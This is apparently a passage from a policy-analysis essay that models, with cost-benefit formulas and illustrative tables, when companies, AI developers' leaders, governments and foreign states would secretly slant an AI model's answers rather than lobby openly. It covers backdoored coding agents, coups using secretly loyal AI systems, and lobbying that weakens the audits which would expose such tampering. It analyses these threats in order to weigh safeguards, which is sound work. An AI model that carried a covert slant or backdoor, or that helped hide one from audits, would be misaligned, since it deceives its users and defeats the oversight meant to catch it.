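The industry then became more cautious. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Shortly before the November election, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan reports that the most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

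These defeats don't prove that the money backfired. Democrats did very well that year, and Stan reports that most Republicans supported by either network lost in the closest races. The networks' victories are also hard to interpret. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries by the summer, but a super PAC can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows how this worked for the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

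White also explains why an industry might want everyone to see its money. Much of the crypto network's power in Congress came from legislators' fear that it would spend against them. But opponents and journalists can see the money too, and it loses much of its power after a few expensive defeats.

The advertisements were public, but some of the money behind them was less open. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Public First works alongside a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed.

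Public proposals attract opponents too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law requiring leading developers to assess risks and accept outside testing. Under the law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

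The charge has some basis. A safety review that costs $10 million is trivial for a developer with $10 billion in revenue but takes a tenth of the revenue of one with $100 million. But Amodei aimed the proposals at the leading developers, including Anthropic. Because the proposals are public, anyone can check who would bear the costs and suggest an exemption for smaller companies. If a developer had secretly trained its chatbot to praise such a law, it would have avoided that argument for a while. Once exposed, it would have struggled to persuade anyone that the law was meant for public safety.

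### When secrecy avoids opposition

Secrecy works best against opposition when the decision has been made and is hard to reverse before anyone finds out. A supplier that won a contract through a slanted comparison of bids may have finished the work before the slant is discovered. Levin cites Russia's leak of hacked Democratic Party documents in 2016. Investigators later traced the leak to Moscow, but the election result stood. Levin believes the leak decided that result, though this is hard to prove in such a close race.

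Whoever discovers the tampering may also keep quiet, as Swiss intelligence did about Crypto AG. If the tampering does become public, an actor with little reputation to lose may not care. When the actor is outside the company that developed the model, customers may direct their anger at the developer unless somebody traces the change to its source.

If the influence has to survive in public, secrecy only postpones opposition. Suppose an oil company slants the model that an environment ministry uses, and the ministry adopts a weaker emissions rule. Environmental groups would probably fight the rule as soon as they read the draft. If the tampering comes to light two years later, they can demand that the ministry start again. People who never cared about emissions will object as well, because they don't want anyone secretly influencing their government. Officials who sincerely supported the weaker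 rule will have to explain that nobody tricked them.

The developer's own leaders risk the largest backlash, because they sell the same model to customers with no interest in the original dispute. If they slanted its answers about a tax bill, they would have to convince every hospital and bank using it that they hadn't changed anything else.

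## Putting the terms together for different actors

A spy who risks only a diplomatic protest can accept a smaller gain from tampering than a chief executive whose company could lose all its bank and hospital customers. But the chief executive can change a model almost for free, while the spy has to break in or recruit somebody. We have to measure gains, risks, duration and costs on one scale to tell which of them would rather tamper than lobby.

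### Two formulas

To the actor, tampering with a model is worth

$$\frac{p\,g-h\,L}{h+r+d}-c$$

and open influence is worth

$$\frac{q\,G}{s+d}-k$$

The values in the table are illustrative and the units are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p·g* | Chance that tampering works, times its yearly gain if it does | 100 |
| *h* | Exposure rate | 0.1 a year |
| *L* | Total loss on exposure, from penalties and backlash | 300 |
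| *r* | Rate at which updates erase the slant | 1 a year |
| *d* | Discount rate (how much less the actor values a gain for each year of delay) | 0.05 |
| *c* | Cost of tampering | 20 |
| *q* | Chance that an open campaign succeeds | 0.2 |
| *G* | Yearly gain if it does | 60 |
| *s* | Rate at which opponents reverse the result | 0.05 a year |
| *k* | Cost of the campaign | 30 |

While the slant is in place, it brings in *p·g* a year on average. Each year there is also a chance *h* of losing *L*, so the actor should subtract an average yearly loss of *h·L*. Dividing the yearly result by the rate at which the slant ends gives the total, because a slant that ends at a rate of once a year lasts one year on average, and one that ends at a rate of 0.1 a year lasts ten. Exposure and updates can both end the slant, so the formula adds their rates. It also adds the discount rate, because a gain that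 shrinks by 5% for each year of delay is worth about the same as one with a 5% chance of disappearing each year. Finally, the actor subtracts the cost of tampering. The second formula works the same way, except that exposure can't end an influence that is already public.

In the example, the slant brings in 100 a year and expected losses are 30 a year, leaving 70. Dividing by 1.15 gives 61, and subtracting the cost of tampering leaves about 41. The open campaign brings in only 12 a year on average (0.2 × 60), but opponents take 20 years on average to reverse a win. Dividing 12 by 0.1 gives 120, and subtracting the cost of the campaign leaves 90. Tampering is therefore worth doing, but open influence is worth more than twice as much, mainly because its gains last longer.

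The order changes if the actor's chance of winning openly falls below about 12%. It almost changes if updates erase the slant only every two years (*r* = 0.5), which would make tampering worth 88. But tampering loses money once the exposure rate rises above about 0.25.

The formula overstates the value of tampering because it leaves out losses from exposure after an update erases the slant. An engineer can still confess after that, and a customer can still test an old copy of the model. If a 2% yearly risk of exposure remained forever, with the same loss, the value of tampering would fall from 41 to about -34. If that risk ended after five years, when most federal prosecutions become impossible, the value would be about 19.

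### Four actors

The next table keeps the yearly gains, discount rate and campaign cost, and changes the other terms for each actor. The values are again invented, but the differences between the rows are based on the evidence on access, exposure, duration, law and backlash.

| Actor | *h* | *L* | *r* | *c* | Tampering is worth | *q* | *s* | Open influence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
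| Ordinary company | 0.15 | 300 | 1 | 60 | −14 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 90 |
| Developer's leader | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 5 | 120 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 90 |
| Government in office | 0.1 | 150 | 0.3 | 10 | 179 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 210 |
| Foreign state | 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 40 | 32 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

### An ordinary company or interest group

To tamper with a model, an ordinary company needs an accomplice inside the developer. The bribe makes tampering expensive, the accomplice may talk, and people on both sides could go to prison. In the example, the company loses 14 by tampering, whereas lobbying needs only a 5% chance of success to break even.

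Banerjee and Aarne consider how somebody could make money from tampering if hedge funds rely on AI models: buy a company's shares, then make a model too optimistic about them. They doubt this would be worth the trouble, because nobody could predict how far traders would follow the model, regulators look for unusual trades, and simpler financial crimes take less work.

Companies' behaviour suggests that they normally seek influence openly, even on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that lobbyist activity on AI issues had grown by 265% in three years, with clients in virtually every sector. Many companies also have staff who can support a campaign. *Investing in Political Expertise* (Hall and Sun, 2026) used job listings to identify more than 250,000 people in policy roles in the United States. It estimates that companies' policy teams are very roughly 13 times as large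 as their lobbying teams, and that the two tend to grow together. A company that already has such a team may need to spend little on one more campaign.

A company can also get secrecy without tampering with a model. Denes and Scanlon (2025), in *Shining a Light on Firms’ Political Connections*, found that large American companies greatly increased their use of dark money after the court decisions of 2010, alongside their lobbying and open donations. Companies that gave dark money received more government contracts and subsidies. They may have given because they were already competing for government work, so the donations didn't necessarily win the contracts. But a company choosing between a legal secret donation and a criminal conspiracy with an engineer would choose the donation.

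The exception is a company that politicians avoid but that finds an engineer who already shares its views. The company pays no bribe and faces less risk of hold-up, so its cost and exposure rate might fall back to those of the original example. Tampering would then be worth 41, while lobbying with a 5% chance of success would be worth nothing.

### A developer's leader

The head of an AI developer can slant a model with little effort and few people, and can restore the slant after an update. But exposure would do the developer great harm, because every customer would doubt the product. In the table, tampering comes out ahead of open influence, 120 to 90.

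Tampering loses that advantage over open influence if the exposure rate rises from 5% to just over 6%, because with a possible loss of 1,000, each extra percentage point adds 10 a year to the leader's expected loss. At about 10%, tampering loses money. A leader who is sure of the staff's silence and one who has slight doubts could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

The choice also depends on what the leader wants. A leader who wants lighter regulation needs a law or a favourable rule, and slanting a chatbot doesn't enact either. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that AI companies' lobbying jumped in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. But legislation won't help a leader who wants people to forget a fraud suit against them. For private aims like this, *q* is close to zero, and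 the open alternatives are a public relations campaign or an embarrassing published policy. Leaders are therefore most tempted to tamper when they would be ashamed to ask for the same thing in public.

### A government in office

A government can change the rules itself, so its open route is much better than anyone else's. For instance, the government published the 2025 executive order on neutral models, which reached developers through federal purchasing. Successors can reverse such measures more easily than laws, so the table gives governments a higher *s*, but their high chance of success more than makes up for that.

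Secret tampering is also attractive to a government. A government can offer a developer contracts, the officials involved face few penalties under American law, and the agencies best able to find the slant may work for the same president. Open influence still comes out ahead in the table, but only by 210 to 179.

We should therefore expect a government to act openly where it has authority and to be most tempted by secrecy where it doesn't. For example, it can set purchasing rules in public, but it can't lawfully order a chatbot to favour its candidates. If an open attempt to get that favouritism had a 5% chance of success, it would lose 15 on average. The possible loss from tampering might be larger than in the table, because the opposition could win the election and open the government's files, but tampering would still be worth 79 if that loss were four times as large.

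### A foreign state

A foreign government has no vote in another country's legislature, and its lobbyists may have to register there. Its intelligence officers can stay at home, beyond the reach of the target country's courts. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a state that gets caught faces diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions. With low values for both *q* and *L*, tampering beats open influence by 32 to 0.

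Access limits such an actor far more than money does. Banerjee and Aarne note that even rich states have a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws to break in with and may not want to waste them on minor targets. A state that uses a flaw or a recruit to slant a chatbot therefore gives up whatever else it could have done with them, such as reading a defence ministry's email. A small shift in opinion about a trade agreement probably isn't worth that, but a backdoor in a model that writes software for banks and defence contractors might be. If the backdoor brought in 300 a year instead of 100, tampering would be worth 192.

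Exposure might even bring the state some benefits. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a subverted coding agent, the developer discovers the tampering after nine months. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, so American companies and agencies have to rewrite years of work, and Chinese AI and software companies gain customers abroad. A state that expected this would set *L* much lower, possibly below zero. But the victim could respond with more than a protest, and the attacking country's own AI companies might lose foreign customers who feared the same treatment.

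A state with enough open leverage, as the United States had in the Argentine election, has less reason to tamper. If a foreign state's chance of succeeding openly were 20% rather than 5%, open influence would be worth 90 to it.

### A bid for lasting power

The formulas assume that courts, customers and voters can still punish the actor after exposure. An actor who uses secretly loyal AI systems to take over a government may gain control of the courts, and so avoid *L* entirely. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the leaders of such a coup could stay in power indefinitely, with AI systems pursuing the leaders' goals far into the future. Leaders can't get this through open politics, because they have to face voters again.

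Suppose a successful bid is worth *W*, and the actor suffers the loss *L* only if it fails. The bid is worth making if its chance of success is above

$$\frac{L+c}{W+L}$$

For the developer's leader in the table, with *L* at 1,000 and *c* at 5, a prize of 10,000 would make a bid worthwhile at a 9% chance of success. Doubling the penalty would raise that threshold to 17%. But if the leader valued lasting power at 100,000, a 1% chance would be enough at the original penalty. Penalties therefore do much less to deter someone who wants power badly, and keeping the chance of success close to zero matters more.

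That chance depends on how much military and government work AI systems do, and on whether one person can control them all. *AI-Enabled Coups* accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but points out that some, such as government oversight of a developer, can't be removed by any single leader. Leaders may also think about seizing power only once they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards can work by preventing one from arising.

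Even ambitious people have a reason to support such safeguards in advance. A chief executive who doesn't yet know which company will build the strongest AI might prefer that nobody can seize power with it, since a competitor could succeed. That reason weakens as the executive's own company pulls ahead.

### Lobbying to protect a secret

An actor with enough money can lobby and tamper at the same time, and the two can support each other. If a developer's leader persuades legislators to weaken audits, the exposure rate falls and tampering becomes more valuable.

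Research on corporate fraud suggests how much this could matter. In Yu's sample of large frauds detected between 1998 and 2004, firms that lobbied evaded detection for 117 days longer on average than firms that didn't, and regulators were 38% less likely to catch them. Fraudulent firms also spent 77% more on lobbying than honest ones. Suppose lobbying cut the whole exposure rate by 38%, which is a generous assumption because regulators are only one source of exposure. Tampering would rise from 41 to 53 in the original example but from 120 to 176 for the developer's leader, because leaders have more to lose from exposure and so benefit more from weak audits.

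Political connections may also reduce the penalty. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that politically connected firms were less likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and received lower penalties when they did. Donations to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC were the most effective. *Former members of the US Congress and fraud enforcement* reports a similar pattern for companies with former members of Congress on their boards, whose frauds stayed hidden longer.

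These companies may have been better at hiding fraud regardless of their connections. Cause and effect are clearer for firms that already know they are under investigation. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* followed nearly two decades of SEC investigations and found that politically active firms increased their lobbying spending by about 32% in response. To check that the investigations caused the increase, Steel used cases in which a firm came under scrutiny partly because the SEC was examining its whole industry. Chief executives also donated more to campaigns, increasingly to incumbents. These findings show that firms seek protection when regulators approach, but not that they receive it.

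Some of this protective lobbying may be hidden. *Corporate Shadow Lobbying* (2026), a preliminary draft, used location data from 179 million smartphones to follow lobbyists' movements when the American tax agency launched three audit campaigns in 2019. Firms under the new audits sent up to one more lobbyist each to the agency's headquarters in the following weeks. Location data can't show what anyone said, so some of these visits may have been about routine tax questions.

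Lobbying against audits is weak evidence of tampering, however, because honest developers may also dislike audits for their cost and the risk of leaking trade secrets. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (June 2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides had gone to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. A company with nothing to hide can still want one federal rule instead of fifty state ones.

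Developers don't always oppose audits either. In September, OpenAI supported parts of a federal bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An honest developer may gain from an audit that a dishonest competitor would fail. But a developer could also support audits of catastrophic risks, knowing that the auditors wouldn't look for political slants.

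A company that does both could also lose its good reputation and a favourable law if somebody discovered that it had tampered with a model. If exposure also meant losing a law worth 120 to the actor in the original example, tampering would be worth about 30 instead of 41. In a healthy political system, successful lobbyists should therefore be more cautious about tampering, but that caution may disappear if their connections also protect them from investigation.

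### How rules change the choice

The next table shows how four kinds of rule would affect the two actors for whom tampering came out as the better option. The size of each effect is an assumption.

| Rule | Assumed effect | Developer's leader (120 before) | Foreign state (32 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Adds 0.05 to *h* | −5 | 27 |
| Whistleblower protection | Adds 0.02 to *h* | 66 | 30 |
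| Three equal suppliers | Cuts *p·g* to a third | −47 | −21 |
| Personal penalties on leaders | Adds 200 to *L* | 95 | 32 |

An audit that found the slant about once in 20 attempts would be enough to deter the developer's leader, because the leader has so much to lose. It would hardly deter a foreign state, which has little to fear from exposure.

American states have started to require such audits. According to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, a 2026 Illinois law requires annual independent audits of leading developers. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, so an auditor could meet its requirements without checking how a model describes the developer's owner. Virginia is studying how to license auditors.

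California is setting standards for AI audits and creating a register of auditors, and it forbids anyone not on the register to conduct them. This should keep out firms that sell worthless certificates. But if courts read "audit" broadly, the ban could also discourage the journalists and academics who test chatbots for bias, which would lower the exposure rate.

Federal law could strengthen or weaken audits. A bill released in June 2026 would have required two audits a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years, Sparks* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Replacing state rules with federal audits would raise the exposure rate only if the federal auditors looked for slants and were independent of the government.

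Whistleblower protection works best against an actor who needs many helpers and does little against a leader who has AI systems do the work. Rewards for reporting can also worsen the principal's hold-up problem, because an accomplice who could collect $2 million from the authorities can demand more than that to stay silent. This should deter tampering even if nobody ever claims the reward.

Using several suppliers is the only rule in the table that makes tampering unprofitable for both actors. If a ministry divides its work equally among three developers' models, a slant in one of them affects only a third of the work, even if nobody notices it. Comparing the models' answers would also raise the exposure rate. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Buying from several providers costs more and does little against a government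 that can pressure every developer.

Penalties on leaders matter because the person who orders the tampering may bear only part of the loss. If the leader owns 20% of the developer, a company-wide loss of 1,000 means a personal loss of only 200, and tampering is worth 220 to the leader instead of 120. Adding a personal penalty of 800 would bring that back to 120. But penalties deter less when exposure is less likely. In the original example, a loss of about 770 makes tampering unprofitable at an exposure rate of 0.1, but at 0.01 the loss would have to be about 7,900.

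### Disclosure and darker channels

Rules that force lobbyists to disclose more could make tampering relatively more attractive. If disclosure halved the chance of success in the original example, open influence would be worth 30, less than the 41 from tampering. Actors who dislike publicity might then turn to AI models, or they might turn to something easier.

The history of American lobbying suggests that they would look for something easier. People don't have to register as lobbyists under federal law if they spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) studied former members of Congress and former congressional staff who joined lobbying firms without registering. A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when one of them joined, mostly from new clients. A registered lobbyist of median skill brings in about the same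 amount, which is hard to explain if the new hires really spent so little time lobbying.

In the paper's 2020 version, d'Este and colleagues found hardly any of these people before 2005 and rapid growth from 2007. That year, Congress temporarily barred its former members and senior staff from lobbying their old colleagues. In 2009 the Obama administration barred recently registered lobbyists from taking jobs at agencies they had lobbied. Registering could now keep someone from a career in government, so the restrictions on registered lobbyists may have led more people to avoid registering than disclosure did. The amounts were also modest, at about 1.8% of large lobbying firms' revenue.

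Other gaps in disclosure may be larger. *Corporate Shadow Lobbying* found that about 40% of the firms that sent lobbyists to the tax agency had disclosed no lobbying. The share was 72% among firms that went through trade associations, which don't have to say which members they represent. Firms that a think tank had publicly named for paying no tax were more likely to lobby without disclosure after the agency selected them for audit. All of this undisclosed lobbying may have been legal.

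An ordinary company that wants to hide its influence would most readily turn to a trade association or an unregistered adviser, both of which are much easier to find than a corrupt engineer. Tighter disclosure rules would therefore probably push few such companies towards tampering. The leader of an AI developer is different because they already have access to the model.

Disclosure also has benefits that could outweigh this risk. Shanor and colleagues argue that traceable money makes politicians follow public opinion more closely, and they recommend broader disclosure of lobbying and of executives' donations. Denes and Scanlon found that companies reveal their dark money when hiding it does them more harm, so pressure can also lead companies to disclose their influence. A legislature worried about tampering could tighten disclosure and audits together, so that neither undisclosed donations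 nor slanted models become an easy alternative to open influence.

### People who don't calculate

Many actors would never make this comparison. Companies use even legal influence less than the formulas suggest they should. *Corporate Shadow Lobbying* cites research showing that fewer than 10% of listed American companies have ever reported lobbying, although some studies find that it brings enormous returns. Hidden lobbying could explain part of the gap. Other researchers think that investors dislike the political risk or that most companies don't know how to lobby. If so many companies pass up legal lobbying, few will be looking for criminal ways to gain influence.

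People who do consider tampering may misjudge the risk of exposure. In the original example, an executive who puts that risk at 0.1 expects to gain 41. If the true risk is 0.3, the executive should expect to lose about 13. Overconfident actors will tamper when it is against their own interests, and better audits will deter them only if they hear about the audits and believe they work. A leader who has just watched a competitor's scandal may make the opposite mistake out of fear and overestimate the risk for years.

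Some tampering will involve hardly any calculation. Whoever changed Grok's instructions at 3:15 in the morning probably hadn't weighed later penalties against immediate gains. Penalties do little to stop an angry or impulsive employee, but requiring two people to approve every change might stop them.

Scruples could be the strongest restraint, because many executives would refuse to deceive their users whatever they stood to gain. But people can often describe what they are doing in a way that makes them more comfortable with it. Banerjee and Aarne note that news networks have editorial policies and social media companies moderate content, so it is already hard to tell editorial standards from enforced loyalty. A leader who quietly softens a chatbot's answers about a lawsuit may think of it as correcting unfair coverage.
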